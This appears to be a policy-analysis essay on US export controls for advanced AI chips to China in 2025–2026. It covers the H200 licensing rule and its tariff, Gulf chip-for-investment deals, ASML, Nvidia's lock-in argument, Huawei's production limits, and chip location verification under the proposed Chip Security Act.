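On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell better chips, the H200 and the MI325X, to China, and that the government would receive a 25% share. This went well beyond the H20 decision, which had reopened a trade that was legal until April. The H200 had never been legal to sell in China without a licence, and its total processing performance (TPP) is 6.7 times the H20's.

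The announcement had no legal effect. The rule that implemented it took effect more than five weeks later, on 15 January 2026, and moved H200 applications to case-by-case review. Kessler defended the change in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release, saying that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology industry.

To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second, so BIS seems to have set both limits just above it. Nvidia's H200 is well below both limits, but its Blackwell chips, including the cut-down B30A, exceed the TPP limit. BIS also excluded any chip not already on sale in the United States when it published the rule, so a new chip designed to fit the limits would not qualify.

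The policy also caps a company's exports of each chip model to China and Macau at 50% of what the company has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. The cap is measured in TPP, which is the same for all chips of a model, so it is equivalent to counting chips. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could apply to send up to 500,000 to China. The count runs from the model's launch to the date of the application, so the allowance does not shrink when American buyers move on to newer chips. A model made only for China would have almost no allowance, because few Americans would have bought it. That probably excludes the H20 from the new policy, although the H20 is much weaker than the H200.

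The Bureau of Industry and Security also set conditions that are harder to check. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American order for its advanced chips or take foundry capacity from chips for American users. Two months earlier, Nvidia had told investors that foundry capacity was one of the limits on its supply, according to a VectorShift summary. When production lines are full, it is difficult to show that making another H200 does not use capacity needed for someone else's chips.

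The exporter must also confirm that the chips are not for military use and describe how the Chinese buyer will screen its own customers. If the buyer rents out computing power, it must not give military users remote access to the chips. It also needs BIS's approval to share models trained on the chips with anyone not named in the application. BIS can check what an exporter submits, but much of this information comes from the Chinese buyer, and American officials have limited ways to see who logs in to a data centre in China.

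Finally, for every shipment, an independent American laboratory must test a sample in the United States to confirm the performance figures. The laboratory cannot have a financial stake in any party to the sale.

### How the government collects its 25%

The government collects the 25% through an import tariff that it introduced at the same time as the January rule, which contains no fee. This method works only because of the testing requirement and another detail of the rule.

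TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and Nvidia could ordinarily ship it from there to China. But case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States. Exports from abroad still face a presumption of denial, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). Nvidia therefore has to bring the chips into the United States, where the laboratory tests them, before sending them to China. The tariff is due when the chips enter the country. It uses the same performance thresholds as the export rule, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

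The legal basis for the tariff is Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. The law firm analysis on JD Supra treats the export rule and the Section 232 action as two parts of the same policy. The tariff has a much stronger legal basis than the August deal had, because Congress has authorised tariffs on imports and the constitutional ban covers only taxes on exports. An opponent could still argue that a tariff on chips imported only to be re-exported is effectively an export tax. Nvidia has the best standing to bring that case, but it needs the licences and so has reason not to sue.

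Unlike the 15% share, the tariff is a percentage of the chips' value when they enter the country, and it is due even if the later sale falls through. Nvidia reported that it could not pass any of the cost on to its Chinese customers.

### Other decisions in 2026

The administration also eased some controls unrelated to the H200. On 10 July 2026 it loosened export controls on the United Arab Emirates, which made it easier to send Nvidia chips there.

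The Commerce Department also held back from new restrictions. By July it had gone nine months without adding a Chinese company to the Entity List, the longest gap in more than a decade, according to Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee. American companies need a licence to supply anyone on that list and usually cannot get one. Reuters reported, in an article carried by AsiaOne, that officials had flagged the AI developer DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies as security risks, but that the department had delayed listing them to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. A count of new regulations would miss this leniency, because decisions not to list a company do not appear in the published rules.

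Guidance that the department issued on 31 May partly tightened the controls by addressing a possible loophole through which foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies may have obtained Blackwell chips. Bill Huizenga, a Republican on the same committee, complained that the guidance let those companies keep chips they already had. Kessler replied that a company without a licence for its chips should report the violation, but this did not satisfy Huizenga.

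### What reached China

Nvidia received its first H200 licence in February 2026. By May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy the chip, reportedly including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Nvidia had not delivered any. On 14 July Kessler told Congress that exports had begun and were "minimal". Quaggin (2026) reports in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* that he also called them trivial.

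Larger shipments followed that summer. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by mid-August, according to a Financial Times report in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). The United States had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000. The licensed quantities are small relative to Nvidia's total sales, and Nvidia describes them as "small amounts". But the H200 has the same TPP as the H100, so 100,000 of them is about twice what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed a typical second-tier country by default through 2027.

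China's government was again the main obstacle. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the government approved imports case by case and wanted companies to keep most of their licensed chips outside the mainland. This could have made the licences useless, because BIS still presumes denial when a Chinese company wants chips for a data centre in a third country. But Chinese regulators told companies that they could send the chips to Hong Kong. Hong Kong is outside the mainland's customs border, but US export rules treat it as part of China, so the new review policy applies there.

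Data-centre chips for China brought Nvidia less than 1% of its data-centre revenue, or less than $890 million, in the quarter to 26 July 2026. Jensen Huang, then chief executive, had estimated in November 2025 that the Chinese market was worth about $50 billion a year, or $12.5 billion a quarter. In the six months to 26 July 2026, Nvidia also took a $400 million charge for H200 stock and orders it no longer expected to need.

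Nvidia's forecasts in February and August 2026 both assumed no revenue from selling AI processors to Chinese data centres. The company still reported total revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, about double the figure a year earlier. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) reports that Nvidia said on 17 November that it would stop shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China.

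## Do governments soften rules to keep investment and share prices up?

Sometimes they do. In the Gulf chip deals of 2025, the United States openly linked export licences to foreign investment in American data centres. There is much less evidence that investment or share prices changed its policy towards China.

Investment and share prices put pressure on officials in different ways. Investment falls only if companies decide to build less or to build elsewhere, and officials may doubt that they will. Share prices fall as soon as investors expect lower profits, so the pressure doesn't depend on a threat that officials might doubt.

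### How much money is at stake

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). They expect to spend $720–740 billion for the full year, up from the roughly $640 billion they expected in January. With Oracle included, the total should pass $800 billion, which is more than the five companies' combined operating cash flow, according to Van Nieuwerburgh's *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026). The companies therefore rely increasingly on leases, private credit and other outside money, so a rule that worried lenders could slow construction even if the companies still wanted to build.

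Those totals cover the whole world and include some spending unrelated to AI. *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) puts US spending on data centres and the equipment inside them at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. The US now invests more in data centres and other computing hardware than in housing, according to *U.S. economy hits pivotal milestone* (Ma, 2026).

Data centre investment adds much less to American GDP than the amount spent. Furman estimates that by the third quarter of 2026 this investment exceeded its 2015–2022 trend by 1.3% of GDP. He assumes that 75% of the excess went on imports, which add nothing to American GDP, leaving about 0.3% of GDP. A simulation with the Federal Reserve's economic model, which also allows for changes in interest rates, gives about the same answer.

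Furman finds that the stock market boom matters more to the economy than the buildout, because people spend more when their shares rise. The buildout alone has lowered unemployment by about 0.1 percentage points, while the two together have lowered it by about 0.3 points and raised GDP by about 0.6%. In his simulation, reversing both lowers growth by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter point in the second, well short of a recession. He warns that this is only one model. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) also found that AI investment contributed less to growth once they accounted for imports. Higher productivity has not yet made up the difference, as Federal Reserve economists still see only small effects from AI (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, 2026).

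But officials act on what they believe, and a far more alarming number was circulating in autumn 2025. Fortune (2025) reported an earlier calculation by Furman that investment in computing equipment and software had accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of that year. Furman thought that without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would probably have helped other industries make up some of that growth, but it was easy to conclude from the figure that the economy would hardly have grown without AI. The number became known after the government had agreed to license Nvidia's H20 chip for China but before it agreed to allow the more powerful H200, so it could have influenced only the second decision.

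It is also unclear why a ban on sales to China would reduce investment in America. Microsoft's finance chief said in October 2026 that the company still could not meet demand, according to Chittum's *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026). American cloud companies that are short of computing power can buy many of the chips that China cannot. The H20, which had few buyers outside China, was an exception.

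### Nvidia's pledge and the H20

On 14 April 2025 Nvidia announced that it and its partners would make up to $500 billion of AI equipment in the United States over four years. TSMC would make chips in Arizona, while Foxconn and Wistron would assemble computers in Texas. The $500 billion was the value of the planned output, which was much more than the cost of the factories, and Nvidia's partners would pay for much of the construction.

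Five days before Nvidia announced its manufacturing plan, the government told the company that the H20 needed an export licence. That same day, NPR reported that officials had dropped a plan to restrict the chip after Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised new investment in American data centres. Any reprieve had ended by the day of the announcement, when the government told Nvidia that the licence requirement would stay in force indefinitely. President Trump welcomed the factories and promised fast permits for them, but the H20 stayed blocked for another three months.

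The pledge therefore did not prevent the restriction. It might still have helped Nvidia in July, when the government agreed to grant licences, but the order of events does not show whether it did. Huang had met Trump shortly before the July decision, and the United States was in trade talks with China. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the decision to those talks and said he wanted Chinese developers to keep using American technology. He did not present it as a reward for the factories.

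Nvidia had another reason to promise American production. The administration was preparing tariffs on imported chips, and in August Trump said companies building in the United States would be exempt from a planned 100% tariff. A pledge made to avoid a tariff would look the same as one made to obtain export licences. Some of the investment was already under way, since TSMC had been building in Arizona for years.

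Fear of a falling share price fits the dates even less well. Nvidia's shares fell about 7% on 16 April 2025, the day after it disclosed the H20 requirement, but the government kept the requirement in place. It changed its mind in mid-July, within a week of Nvidia becoming the first company worth $4 trillion.

### Chips for investment in the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia needed American licences to import advanced AI chips, and both had money to invest. In March 2025 the White House announced that the UAE would invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Saudi Arabia promised $600 billion when Trump visited the region in May. During the trip Nvidia agreed to supply Humain, a new Saudi state-backed AI company, starting with 18,000 of its latest chips. The UAE and the United States announced a data centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw five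 gigawatts of power. Reuters reported a preliminary understanding that the UAE could import 500,000 top Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth going to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies operating there.

Under the agreement, the UAE also had to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. American officials enforced this requirement. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2025 that the chip sales had stalled for almost five months, to Huang's frustration, because Lutnick wanted the Emirati investments settled first. Bloomberg then reported that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had approved the first Nvidia sales after the UAE made concrete plans to match them with investment. In November the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, or the equivalent. A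 day earlier, the Saudi crown prince had told Trump that his country would raise its investment pledge to almost $1 trillion.

This is strong evidence that investment affected decisions about chip exports, because the investment was a condition of approval. But the chip companies neither provided the investment nor controlled the negotiation. The Gulf states could not get chips of the same quality elsewhere, and the United States used its power over licences to secure the investment. Nvidia wanted the sales to go ahead sooner and had to wait. The administration also had a strategic reason to agree, since it wanted the region to build on American rather than Chinese technology.

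The headline sums deserve some scepticism, since $1.4 trillion over ten years averages $140 billion a year, about a quarter of the UAE's annual GDP. Officials who loosen a rule in return for such a pledge make an immediate concession for money that may arrive late or not at all. Lutnick's insistence on concrete plans reduced that risk but did not remove it.

### ASML and Project Beethoven

ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, explicitly pressured its own government. In January 2024 its chief executive, Peter Wennink, warned that ASML would expand elsewhere if it could not bring enough skilled workers to the Netherlands. About 40% of its Dutch workforce came from abroad. Parliament had supported limits on foreign students and a cut in a tax break for skilled migrants, and anti-immigration parties had just done well in an election. ASML also needed housing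 for its workers, better transport, and more electricity than the local grid could easily supply.

In March the newspaper De Telegraaf reported that the Dutch government had formed a confidential group, code-named Beethoven, to keep ASML from expanding abroad. France was reportedly one of the alternatives. On 28 March the government announced €2.5 billion for housing, roads, public transport, the electricity grid and technical education in the region around Eindhoven, where ASML has its headquarters. Education would receive €450 million up to 2030 and €80 million a year after that. The cabinet said it expected ASML would now continue to invest and keep its headquarters in the Netherlands.

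The following month ASML and the city of Eindhoven signed a letter of intent for a new site with room for 20,000 employees. Later in 2024 the next government abandoned a planned tax on share buybacks, which ASML and other large companies had opposed, and reversed much of the cut to the migrants' tax break.

ASML warned that it might expand elsewhere, and the government responded with a funding package, giving the company's future as a reason. But nobody outside ASML can say how much it would have built abroad without the package. Its existing work depends on specialised suppliers and engineers around Eindhoven and would have been slow and expensive to move, so the threat was credible only for new growth. ASML already had large sites in the United States that could have taken some of that growth. The region also needed housing and train services regardless of what ASML did.

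Project Beethoven did not loosen export controls. The Dutch government had partly revoked a licence for ASML sales to China at the start of 2024, and in September it extended its licensing rules to two more machine models. The September change cost ASML little, because the United States already controlled those models and the Dutch rule mainly moved the licensing decision to the Dutch government. A week earlier, Prime Minister Dick Schoof had said that the government would take ASML's economic interests into account in considering further controls. Concern for the company may therefore have kept the Dutch rules milder than the United States wanted, but ASML won its visible concessions on taxes, housing and infrastructure. Those concessions cost the Dutch government money but avoided the dispute with the United States that looser export controls would have brought.

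### Which investments could really move?

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt AI campus costs about $8.2 billion. About two-thirds of this pays for computing equipment and the rest, roughly $2.7 billion, for the property and its power infrastructure. Before construction starts, a company could put the whole campus in another country. Afterwards it could in principle move the computers abroad, but it would lose the rest of its investment and months of computing time. Hyperscalers therefore have the most leverage over rules that officials discuss before the companies commit to new sites.

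To move abroad, a company also needs a country that can host its data centres. Reliable power, transmission lines and suitable land have become as important to AI expansion as better chips, according to Van Nieuwerburgh, and few countries have plenty of all three. Data centres that train models can be far from their users, but those that answer customers' requests often need to be closer. Some customers also require their data to stay in the country.

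American export controls make leaving even harder. A cloud company needs a licence to move advanced chips to Saudi Arabia, though generally not to Japan. The licence comes from BIS, the agency whose rules the company may be trying to escape. Moving also doesn't help a company avoid rules that apply wherever the data centre is, such as the November 2026 controls on remote access by Chinese companies.

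Chip designers have even less investment to withdraw. Nvidia owns few factories, and TSMC already makes most of Nvidia's chips outside the United States. If Nvidia moved its headquarters abroad, the foreign direct product rule would still let the United States control its chips. TSMC has more leverage because it can delay or cancel future American factories, although it also depends on American customers and equipment.

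Local opposition further weakens the threat to withdraw data centres, because mayors have little reason to fear losing a project their voters oppose. Data centres employ few people once they are running, and many residents worry about water and electricity bills. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks such disputes, counted $98 billion of American projects that opponents blocked or delayed between late March and June 2025. That August, Tucson's city council unanimously rejected a large project linked to Amazon.

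National officials may see local refusals differently. Each one makes American sites scarcer, and companies can then argue more plausibly that they will have to build abroad. But a refusal often moves a project only a short distance, so the country keeps the investment that the county or town loses. When Microsoft dropped a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, in October 2025 after residents objected, it said it would look for another in the same part of the state.

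### What happened when Nvidia's shares fell

On 12 November 2026 Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned during a scandal over his personal relationships, including one with a suspected Chinese agent. Early that day the shares were down by over 12%, a drop that would have wiped out roughly $500 billion of Nvidia's market value if it had lasted, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026).

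Most of that loss disappeared within hours. Nvidia closed 4.3% lower, a loss of somewhat less than $200 billion, according to Associated Press's *Wall Street shakes with swings for Nvidia and oil prices* (2026). The S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, fell only 0.4%. The neocloud CoreWeave fell 6.9%, but Nvidia's competitors AMD and Broadcom each rose by more than 5%. Investors seem to have expected AI spending to continue and some of it to move to other suppliers. Over that week, Nvidia lost 12.7% while the S&P 500 gained 2.5%, according to Ro's *Glad I’ve been diversified* (2026). Two weeks earlier, Google's parent company, Alphabet, had also lost $500 billion in a day after disappointing results.

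Nvidia's direct effect on an index is its weight multiplied by the change in its share price. Its weight in the S&P 500 was 8.6% in early October 2026 and 5.7% two months later, according to CFi.CN's *英伟达重挫25%仍绑指数基金 每千元含57元风险几何* (2026). At the lower weight, an 8% fall in Nvidia takes a little under 0.5% off the index. Nvidia fell 8% on 4 December after delaying a financial report, and the index lost 1.5%, so Nvidia directly accounted for more than a quarter of the loss. AMD also fell 8% and CoreWeave more than 12%, according to The New Statesman's *Nvidia shares fall 8% following delayed financial report filing* (2026). Disappointing revenue news from other technology companies had added to the selling.

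The indirect effect can therefore be much larger than Nvidia's index weight suggests, if investors treat bad news about Nvidia as bad news about AI. Something like this may have happened in the week after Huang left, when the S&P 500 fell 8.6%, from 7,561.67 to 6,910.39, according to the market newsletter *Beneath the Index* (Der Stieg, 2026). By the end of that week, the technology-heavy Nasdaq had lost all its gains for the year. Huang's departure cannot explain the whole fall, since markets barely reacted to it at first and other news followed, including new export controls.

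Falling share prices are a political problem for any president. About 73 million American households own mutual funds, and half of them hold funds that track the S&P 500, according to CFi.CN. *Why Donald Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back* (Madhani and Rugaber, 2026) reports that Trump feared Huang's removal was dragging down the stock market and might help China in AI. Trump also had a personal interest, because he held between $12.5 million and $58 million of Nvidia investments at the end of 2025.

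Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang as CEO, and it did so on 23 November. Nvidia gained nearly $1 trillion in value that day (Hilotin, *Nvidia stock surges 31% as Jensen Huang returns as CEO*), but lost part of that gain by the end of the week. Asked whether the share price had influenced him, Trump answered "Probably so", but said that the long term mattered more (Gioino, *'Totally involved'*, 2026). He later claimed to have prevented a "market collapse" (Casiano and Sorace, *Trump says he averted 'market collapse' by pressing Nvidia to reinstate Huang*, 2026).

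This is unusually direct evidence of a politician acting to protect a supplier's share price. Nvidia had not threatened to withdraw investment, and days earlier its board had said it was not considering Huang's return. Trump reacted to the market, much as Lindblom and Block would have predicted, though his friendship with Huang gave him another motive. The board said it had also relied on senior officials' input in concluding that Huang's return posed no national security risk, according to Global Times' *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO with immediate effect* (2026).

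The government did not loosen export controls to calm investors. BIS brought its remote-access rule into force on 19 November, in the middle of a week when the S&P 500 fell 8.6%. The scandal had given officials new reasons to act by making the security risks harder to ignore, but an administration that set export policy mainly by share prices would probably have waited.

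## Does being hard to replace protect suppliers from regulation or expose them to it?

Being hard to replace does both, depending mainly on who would lose the supply. If a rule might leave American companies or the Pentagon short of chips or cloud services, officials have a reason to soften it. If the rule cuts off only China, the lack of a substitute makes it more effective and therefore more attractive. Nvidia has responded by arguing that China can replace its chips.

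### Why customers stay

Nvidia's chips run on CUDA, a software platform launched in 2007. Most AI developers use a framework such as PyTorch rather than writing CUDA code themselves. The framework calls Nvidia's libraries to do the heavy arithmetic and pass data between chips. To move to another company's chips, a developer has to replace those libraries, rewrite any custom code, check that the model still gives the right results and tune everything for speed.

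An example with invented numbers shows how much software can matter. Nvidia offers a cluster for $100 million, and a competitor offers one with the same speed on paper for $70 million. If the competitor's weaker software gets only 60% as much useful work out of each chip, the customer needs 1.67 times as many chips to match Nvidia's cluster and pays $117 million. The customer also has to pay engineers to make the switch.

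Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training, when they can get them, for at least the next few years. Switching to Chinese chips is easier for running finished models. The Chinese technology analyst Chen Jing said in Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) that Huawei and Cambricon chips can already do much of this work, but that training is harder because thousands of chips have to work together reliably for months. Global Times is a state newspaper with an interest in praising Chinese chips, so Chen's caution about training is more convincing.

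The largest American customers depend less on CUDA. Google and Amazon design their own chips and can afford the engineers to support them, and Anthropic trains models on both companies' chips. AI coding agents may also make it cheaper for smaller companies to switch.

A customer ready to switch from Nvidia still has to find other chips. TSMC makes most of those too, and they use memory from the same three companies. While supply is short, Nvidia can choose which customers to serve first. The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia* reports that Jensen Huang has always closely watched how Nvidia divides its chips among cloud companies, and that questions are growing about a possible glut in 2027. A glut would reduce Nvidia's leverage over customers, but they would still depend on CUDA, its software platform.

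Governments and AI developers both depend on a few large cloud companies. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to share a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. Britain's competition regulator found in 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30–40% of the British market for cloud infrastructure, and that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider in a year. A failure at Amazon's data centres in Virginia on 20 October 2025 disrupted Britain's tax authority and several British banks. That month OpenAI promised to spend $250 billion with Microsoft and, within a week, another $38 billion with Amazon. Using both companies protects OpenAI against trouble at one of them, but it still depends on hyperscalers.

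This dependence gives officials a reason to be careful with rules that might interrupt cloud services. But cloud companies can't make much use of a threat to withdraw service, because a provider that cut off the Pentagon over a regulation would lose a valuable customer and hand the next contract to a competitor.

### Nvidia's argument for selling to China

Nvidia's argument assumes that Chinese companies will build AI whether or not the United States sells them chips. If they can't buy from Nvidia, they have to buy from Huawei or another Chinese company. Their money pays for the next generation of chips, and their engineers find and fix faults in the software, so Huawei can win customers who would have rejected the earlier product. Once Huawei has chips to spare, it can sell them in the Gulf and Southeast Asia, where developers may also start to build on Chinese technology.

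The United States would then have lost leverage as well as sales, because it can threaten to cut China off only while Chinese developers use American chips. Selling them slightly older chips would keep their programs on CUDA, leave Huawei with fewer customers and help pay for Nvidia's research. The best chips would stay out of China, so American developers would keep their lead. Howard Lutnick made a version of this argument for the H20 licences.

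Some evidence supports Nvidia's argument against export controls. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* finds that Chinese chip development has sped up as American controls have tightened, and that developers have begun to train some models on Chinese chips. But China was subsidising its chip industry long before 2022, so some of this would have happened anyway. Stratechery interprets Nvidia's appeal to Washington as an effort to protect CUDA's dominance. That would give Nvidia a reason to make the argument whether or not it is right.

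### How much can Huawei make?

Huawei is still a long way from replacing Nvidia. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with about 6 million for Nvidia. Huawei's 2026 flagship, the Ascend 950, has about one-seventh of the computing speed of Nvidia's B300 and half that of the H100, which Nvidia began to ship in 2022. They estimate that Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much computing power, given the number of chips and their speed. They expect Huawei to remain about four years behind in 2030.

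The cause is mostly manufacturing. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, cannot buy the lithography machines that TSMC uses, so it fits fewer transistors into the same area. Huawei can make its chips larger, but this raises costs and produces more defects. It can also design them to work with shorter numbers, which need less silicon per calculation. Its main long-term plan is to stack layers of processing silicon, but it will not do this in its AI chips until 2030. Nvidia reportedly plans to do the same in 2028 with denser silicon.

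Huawei also compensates by connecting more chips. Its planned systems connect 8,192, while Nvidia's fastest links join 72 in one rack. Somala and Bye explain that Huawei cannot give thousands of chips full-speed connections at a reasonable cost, so chips further apart communicate more slowly.

Other estimates differ on the size of the gap but agree that it is large. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts the best American chips at about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and projects that this will rise to seventeen times by 2027. It also notes that, on Huawei's roadmap, the new chip for 2026 is less powerful than its predecessor. Later, in September 2026, Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by nine months, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). At the same event, Huawei admitted that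 it could not make enough chips to meet demand.

That admission matters for Nvidia's argument because if Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, an Nvidia sale takes little business away from it. TMTPost's *华为43%，寒武11%* reports that fifteen Chinese AI chip companies are competing for the same production lines, and that Huawei has 43% of SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026 and Cambricon has 11%.

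Suppose that Chinese companies buy 200,000 H200s, as many as the United States cleared ByteDance and Tencent to buy between them. If Huawei would otherwise have made extra chips to supply a share s of that computing power, the sale increases China's total by

200,000 × (1 − s)

If there were plenty of spare factory capacity, s could be close to 1 and the sale would add almost nothing. Huawei's shortage suggests that s is now close to 0, so the sale would add nearly the full 200,000. That is a large amount for China. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100, and Huawei's whole 2026 output would equal about 750,000 H100s if all 1.5 million of its chips were as fast as the Ascend 950.

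Market share can be misleading here. *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (Tom's Hardware) reports analysts' expectations for Chinese chipmakers, and *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) also describes Nvidia's retreat. If Nvidia leaves, Chinese companies can take 90% of the market without making more chips, and their share would rise even if China had less computing power than before.

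Official sales figures also exclude many of the Nvidia chips that Chinese developers use. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled chips and chips rented abroad probably provide almost half of China's AI compute. Many developers have therefore kept using CUDA even without licensed sales. Stricter enforcement would push more of them towards Chinese software. Huawei's production figures don't refute this part of Nvidia's warning, because a chip shortage limits how many customers Huawei can serve but doesn't stop those customers from improving its software.

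### The Chinese government does not want to depend on Nvidia

The plan to keep Chinese developers dependent also works only if the Chinese government allows it. When China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about the H20 in summer 2025, it claimed that American experts had revealed tracking and remote shutdown functions in the company's chips, according to Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025). In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had made for China. Reuters reported in November that new state-funded data centres could use only Chinese AI chips. The case-by-case approvals for the H200 in 2026 continued this policy.

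Chinese companies' behaviour suggests that China still needs Nvidia. Global Times reports that once the government let more H200s in, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of that generation of data-centre chips to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026. That is about a fifth of the $12.5 billion a quarter Huang once hoped for. Chen said that Chinese companies' existing H20s and H200s could support their current operations for another six to twelve months, but that the companies would have more difficulty expanding their clusters to train new models.

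A simpler explanation is that the Chinese government wants the computing power without the dependence. It can allow enough imports to relieve the worst shortages while reserving state-funded projects for Huawei and its domestic competitors. American export licences then help China train models, while Huawei keeps the protected market that Nvidia says it would lose. This seriously weakens Nvidia's argument, because the Chinese government decides how much of the market American chips get, even when the United States allows their sale.

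### Essential or easily replaced?

Nvidia tells officials that Chinese developers value its platform enough to stay on it, but also that controls will soon drive them to Huawei. Both claims can be true if they refer to different times. Nvidia could be essential in 2026 and replaceable in 2032, particularly if controls give its competitors customers and revenue in the meantime. It could also remain essential for training while Chinese chips take over running models.

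But the claims conflict when officials decide on a particular sale. If Huawei can already supply an equivalent chip, a ban does China little harm and a licence creates little dependence. If Huawei cannot, a licence creates more dependence but also gives China computing power it could not otherwise get. Nvidia's case is strongest when Huawei is competitive enough to benefit from Nvidia's lost customers but too weak to keep them if Nvidia returns. The estimates for 2026 put Huawei's hardware well short of that point.

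The comparison also depends on how much a few years matter. Somala and Bye's four-year gap would be a modest benefit if the United States and China were competing for market share over several decades, but a much larger one if AI systems developed by 2030 had decisive military or economic effects. Neither Nvidia's sales nor Huawei's production can settle which case applies.

### When only the supplier knows what is possible

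A supplier also has influence because it understands its products better than the officials who regulate them. S&P Global (2026) reported that experts had raised concerns about staff shortages in US export control. Officials without their own engineers may have to ask a company whether a rule it dislikes would work.

One example is the dispute over the Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress that would require companies to verify where advanced AI chips are. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (March 2026) opposed what it called "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" mechanisms on the chip. A joint letter from the association, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and other trade groups asked Congress to have NIST, the US standards agency, study the options with industry before it passed any requirements.

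Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia was more positive in private. He told MIT Technology Review, in an interview published on 12 November 2026, that Nvidia's reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) adds that Nvidia never put this in writing and did not answer the magazine's questions. Foster has an interest in presenting his bill as practical, so his account alone is not strong evidence.

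Other evidence supports him on the basic technology. Google already tracks its own AI chips for security, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it had built optional software that could indicate which country a chip was in, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says in *The Chip Security Act* that prototypes already work on H100s and that a software update would be enough to add the function.

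The group recommends locating chips by timing a signal. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Because no signal travels faster than light, a round trip of 3 milliseconds means the chip is at most 450 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A smuggler could delay the reply but not speed it up. The group says the method can locate a chip to within about 50 miles.

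A national mandate still might not work. Someone who extracted the secret key could answer the check from another machine. A chip without an internet connection cannot reply, so someone would have to inspect it. Even a successful check cannot recover a chip that has already reached China. The industry association also represents companies whose chips may lack Nvidia's security features, so it may be fair to call an industry-wide requirement "potentially infeasible" even if Nvidia can meet it.

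The industry also objects that foreign customers will stop trusting American chips. Nvidia called hardware tracking and shutdown functions a "gift to hackers and hostile actors", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. The Chinese regulator's complaint shows that even a proposal for tracking can damage goodwill toward a company. But the United States worries more about goodwill among buyers in allied countries than among Chinese buyers, and allied buyers might accept a location check in return for easier access to chips.

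On 30 November 2026, less than three weeks after Foster's interview appeared, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its location software, Fleet Intelligence. The company was under heavy pressure over its sales to China, so Foster may have had little to do with the decision. Still, it is hard for Nvidia to keep calling location checks infeasible when it requires them of some customers. The software covered a little over 100,000 chips, less than 2% of the number Somala and Bye expect Nvidia to make in 2026 alone. Nobody has yet shown that it works on a global scale or against customers determined to cheat.

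### States can coerce companies they need

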